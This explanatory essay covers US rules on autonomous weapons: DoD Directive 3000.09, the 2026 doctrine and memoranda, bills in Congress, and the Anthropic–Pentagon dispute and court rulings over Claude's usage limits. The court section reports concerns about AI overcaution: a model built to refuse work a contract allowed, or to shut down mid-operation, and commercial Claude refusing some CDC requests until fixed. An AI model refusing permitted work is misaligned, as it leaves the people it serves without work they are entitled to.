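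The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the targets or the particular group of targets that an operator has selected. As in the Geneva chair's reading, a drone that hunts any tank of a certain model is therefore autonomous. These categories determine which weapons need approval from senior officials:

| System | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|
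| Drone that finishes an attack on a vehicle its pilot marked | No |
| Supervised ship defence that shoots down incoming missiles | No |
| Drone that hunts any tank of a certain model | Yes |
| Weapon that selects and attacks people by itself | Yes |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Not covered |
| Cyber weapon | Not covered |

The last two rows leave out a lot. Because Maven recommends targets and people order the strikes, the attack on the school in Minab would have fallen outside the directive's review even if every official had followed the rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that selects targets and directs force as a weapon in its own right. That would cover a future version of Maven that could order strikes, but not one that only recommends targets.

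### Two rounds of approval

The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before troops use it. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds, joined by the head of research in the first and the head of acquisition in the second.

Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to bystanders. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or stop or request more instructions. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. Before troops get the weapon, they check the test results, including how it performs under enemy interference, and whether operators can understand it and switch it off. Engineers must have shown that they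 can reprogramme it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, and lawyers must have finished their review.

A weapon needs new approval if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures take it outside the old approval. This is sensible because machine learning systems can fail when conditions change, so a weapon approved for the desert needs new approval for a forest.

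However, Michael Horowitz, who then managed the directive, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The officials could approve an autonomous weapon that targets people, a type of weapon the ICRC wants to prohibit. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

In some respects the Pentagon's rules for its own forces are stricter than the Geneva text. The directive calls for technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and for AI that is traceable and reliable. Three of the four terms that negotiators deleted in September already appear in American policy. This suggests that Washington objected less to the properties than to promising them to other governments, since the Pentagon can waive or rewrite its own directive at any time.

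Outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work. Shortly before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop that no part of the Pentagon had ever triggered the full process (*Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or developers had designed their weapons to avoid it. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons were under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of such weapons until the end of 2029, so at least some elected politicians get this information.

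### New doctrine and a missed deadline

In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to accept only AI contracts that allow "any lawful use". The memo probably didn't remove the requirement for human judgement, because the Pentagon continued to cite the directive containing it as current policy. However, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded that the memo had apparently removed the requirement.

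In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how the armed forces decide what to attack. It didn't publish the new version, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy in June. According to the doctrine, people initiate actions now, but it anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems.

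The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI, includes more than before on limiting civilian harm, and keeps commanders responsible. It describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but didn't explain which decisions are critical.

When a person monitors attacks instead of approving them, an attack goes ahead if the person does nothing. In an invented example, software proposes 100 attacks, ten of them wrong, and an officer has time to examine 60. Those 60 include six wrong proposals, and the officer catches three of them and approves the rest. If every attack needs approval, the army carries out 57, three of them wrong. If every attack goes ahead unless the officer stops it, the army carries out 97, seven of them wrong. Wrong attacks more than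 double, but the army also hits 36 more genuine targets. A losing commander might well accept that trade, so it matters who decides in advance whether commanders may do so.

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, and it defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. The radar networks in Shaya's experiments would have failed this demanding standard badly. The memorandum also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying guidance, which had forbidden agencies to use AI to take people out of decisions on nuclear weapons.

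A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks a rapid update could pose to American troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce those risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December no new version had appeared in public. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a version that it hasn't released, as it did with the targeting doctrine. A law passed in 2023 requires the defense secretary to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress should learn of a new version even if the Pentagon doesn't publish it.

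### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. An internal memo from 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it and 1 October 2027 for starting operations, according to Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

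National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to pass a law to give the command its own budget and buying powers. The memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

A single command could improve human control, because one headquarters could set common standards for training and testing. But its purpose is to get drones into service quickly, and far more money is going to that than to oversight. The Pentagon's existing group for autonomous warfare began with $225 million, and the budget request for the next fiscal year includes about $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the same request would cut the office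 that tests weapons under realistic conditions by two-thirds.

The Pentagon also has few staff to teach its principles for responsible AI. Their office had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026, according to a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the auditors spoke to officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

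### What Congress might require

A directive is easier to change than a law, and several members of Congress want to make human judgement a legal requirement. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put such a provision into its annual defence bill. It would write the directive's reviews into law and require weapons to have a way for people to intervene. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. The provision would also bar AI from ever deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

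Liang notes that the same bill urges the Pentagon to make the most of these technologies, and that the House committee's version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer it was still uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate text.

A separate House bill, the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act* (Beyer, 2026), would require the Pentagon to identify each person responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. For five years, an officer would also have to check every target against a second source or against data not generated solely by AI. Missile defences would be exempt because there is no time for such a check.

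The second check would be an improvement where software has invented a target, but it might not have saved the school in Minab. The outdated label on that building came from a human-made database, so an officer could have satisfied the rule by consulting the old record. The bill would work better if it also required the second source to be recent. The bill would, however, require a report on how often the procedures had prevented or delayed an attack, a figure close to the rejection rate that armies now keep secret.

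### Britain and China

Britain's position is similar to the American one. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the policy, this can mean supervising the weapon in real time or just setting its limits beforehand. A British commander could therefore also launch a weapon that picks its own target. Britain is a party to the 1977 protocol that requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States isn't, but it has reviewed its weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s. Neither country routinely publishes the results.

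China has joined the protocol too. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it told other governments that such weapons must remain under human control. It has not published a detailed internal procedure comparable to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders have no official standard for judging what its armed forces do. American rules may look worse than China's partly because people can read them and find the exceptions.

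### The two limits in Anthropic's contract

Companies can also set limits through their contracts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses that it forbids to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. The terms had always forbidden two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

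According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against using Claude in autonomous weapons because it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could have grave consequences. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. Better engineering could remove the objection to weapons but would strengthen the objection to surveillance.

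The reliability argument has good support from experiments in which language models gave different answers to the same question, but it was rather hypothetical. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to have put Claude or any similar model into an autonomous weapon. A small drone would more likely carry a specialised vision model. The two sides were mainly arguing about who should decide.

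Anthropic and the Pentagon were also arguing about a promise that Anthropic couldn't enforce. The company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use. Its limits depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, as most arms-control agreements without inspectors depend on their parties keeping theirs.

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon got worse after reports that American forces had used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's President Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic reportedly asked how the Pentagon was using the model, and officials worried that the company might try to restrict them. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or use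 the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats don't fit together well, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that the government can't do without it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The war against Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was still part of Maven.

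### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |
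| Main reasoning | The government punished the company for its speech and gave it no chance to respond | The company's restrictions created a risk, whatever its motives |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by imposing the penalty without notice or a hearing. Mondaq explains that Lin read § 3252 as a defence against covert sabotage, not against contract terms that a supplier states openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also pointed out that a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei the day after the designation became final to say they were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his powers as president.

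The appeals court in Washington took a different view of the other law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that the company's intentions were probably noble, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

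The judges seem to disagree about the technology, but both of their descriptions can be true. Anthropic can't access a copy of Claude that is already running on a classified network, but it trains the model before delivery and supplies the next version. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Refusals that the company trains into Claude to prevent misuse are reliability failures to an official who needs an answer.

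The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Neither court ruled on whether AI is reliable enough to control weapons or how much human control the law requires.

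### What other companies accepted

Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately and accepted "any lawful use". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that the agreement also banned domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. The contract language OpenAI published bars its model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit is narrow because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require human control of each attack.

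Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and his January memo required every contract for AI services to include the "any lawful use" clause. But employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

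### Should suppliers set limits on armed forces?

One argument against supplier limits is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. If every supplier added its own rules, an officer might also have to consult several contracts before acting. Companies also can't see the intelligence that might justify an unusual operation. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the government should own the software that coordinates drones, because otherwise a chief executive's decision could leave the armed forces without it.

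These are good reasons why a company shouldn't be able to switch off a weapon during a battle, but they are weaker against terms that both sides agree in advance. A company knows better than its customers where its model fails, and governments routinely accept limits of this kind from manufacturers, such as the maximum load of a lorry. The Pentagon was also free to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

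The comparison with lorries is limited, since an army may decide in an emergency to overload one and take the risk. If Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because they were unreliable, it could have warned the Pentagon and let it decide. Its refusal makes more sense if it also thought that much of the risk would fall on bystanders, who have no say in the decision.

The surveillance limit is harder to defend as technical advice, because it rests on a judgement that the law is inadequate. Citizens might reasonably prefer Congress to make that judgement, but Congress hadn't acted, and a company doesn't have to sell a service it considers wrong just because it is legal. A reasonable position is that suppliers may refuse to sell for certain purposes, as long as they say so beforehand and can't sabotage what they have already sold. Under it, governments may buy elsewhere but may not punish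 suppliers for speaking out. Lin accepted nearly all of this. Katsas didn't accept that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic, but he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

In practice, a supplier's limits restrain an army only while the alternatives are worse. OpenAI's deal showed how quickly the Pentagon could find a replacement, and with an open-weight model there is no supplier to object. The main effect of Anthropic's refusal may have been political. It drew attention to the issue, and Liang lists the dispute among the events behind growing unease in the Senate.

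### Testing weapons that nobody can prove reliable

If engineers can't prove that a weapon is reliable, reviewers have to rely on test results. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in every thousand uses. Testers would need almost 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. An army that changed the software every week would have to run more than 400 trials a day to finish before the next update. The results would apply only to conditions like those in the tests.

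The Pentagon is also trying to speed up its reviews. A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September gives lawyers ten days to review counter-drone weapons once they have the necessary information, and it stops services from repeating a safety review unless something important has changed, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must also weigh the danger of delay, which is fair, because troops under drone attack can die while they wait for a weapon to be approved. Counter-drone weapons mostly shoot at machines, so approving one hastily is less dangerous than hastily approving a weapon that targets people.

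Reviews can be useful without proof, because reviewers can approve a weapon only for a safe setting, such as open sea with no civilian ships, and require a new review for any other setting. The directive's rules on changed surroundings and targets allow for this. Reviewers can't judge every attack in advance, so a legal review that clears a weapon for some uses doesn't make any particular strike lawful.

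This approach relies heavily on monitoring after the weapon enters service, because that is when unfamiliar conditions appear. The directive requires this monitoring, so it is worrying that three of the ten officials who spoke to the auditors didn't know whether their systems would be monitored.

### Who can hold an army to its own rules

The Pentagon went ten years without a major revision of its directive. Then, within nine months of 2026, it changed its contract terms, targeting doctrine and plans for a new command, and the president ordered it to rewrite the directive. A government can tighten unilateral rules just as quickly, which is an advantage over treaties, but rivals and the public have little reason to rely on rules that can change this fast.

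Enforcement mostly falls to officers, who can refuse an unlawful order, and officials, who can withhold approval for a weapon, but both work for the organisation that wants to use it. The family of someone killed by an autonomous weapon couldn't sue under the June memorandum because, like most such documents, it expressly creates no enforceable rights. The San Francisco court protected Anthropic's freedom to criticise the government, but the Washington court rejected the company's retaliation claim. Neither court enforced Anthropic's limits on how the Pentagon used Claude.

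Congress has more power than anyone else outside the Pentagon. It controls the budget, the Senate has to confirm the new command's leader, and the defence committees are entitled to know when the directive changes. In the coming months Congress could restore the testing office's budget or make approval of the new command conditional on regular reports of how often officers reject the targets a machine proposes.
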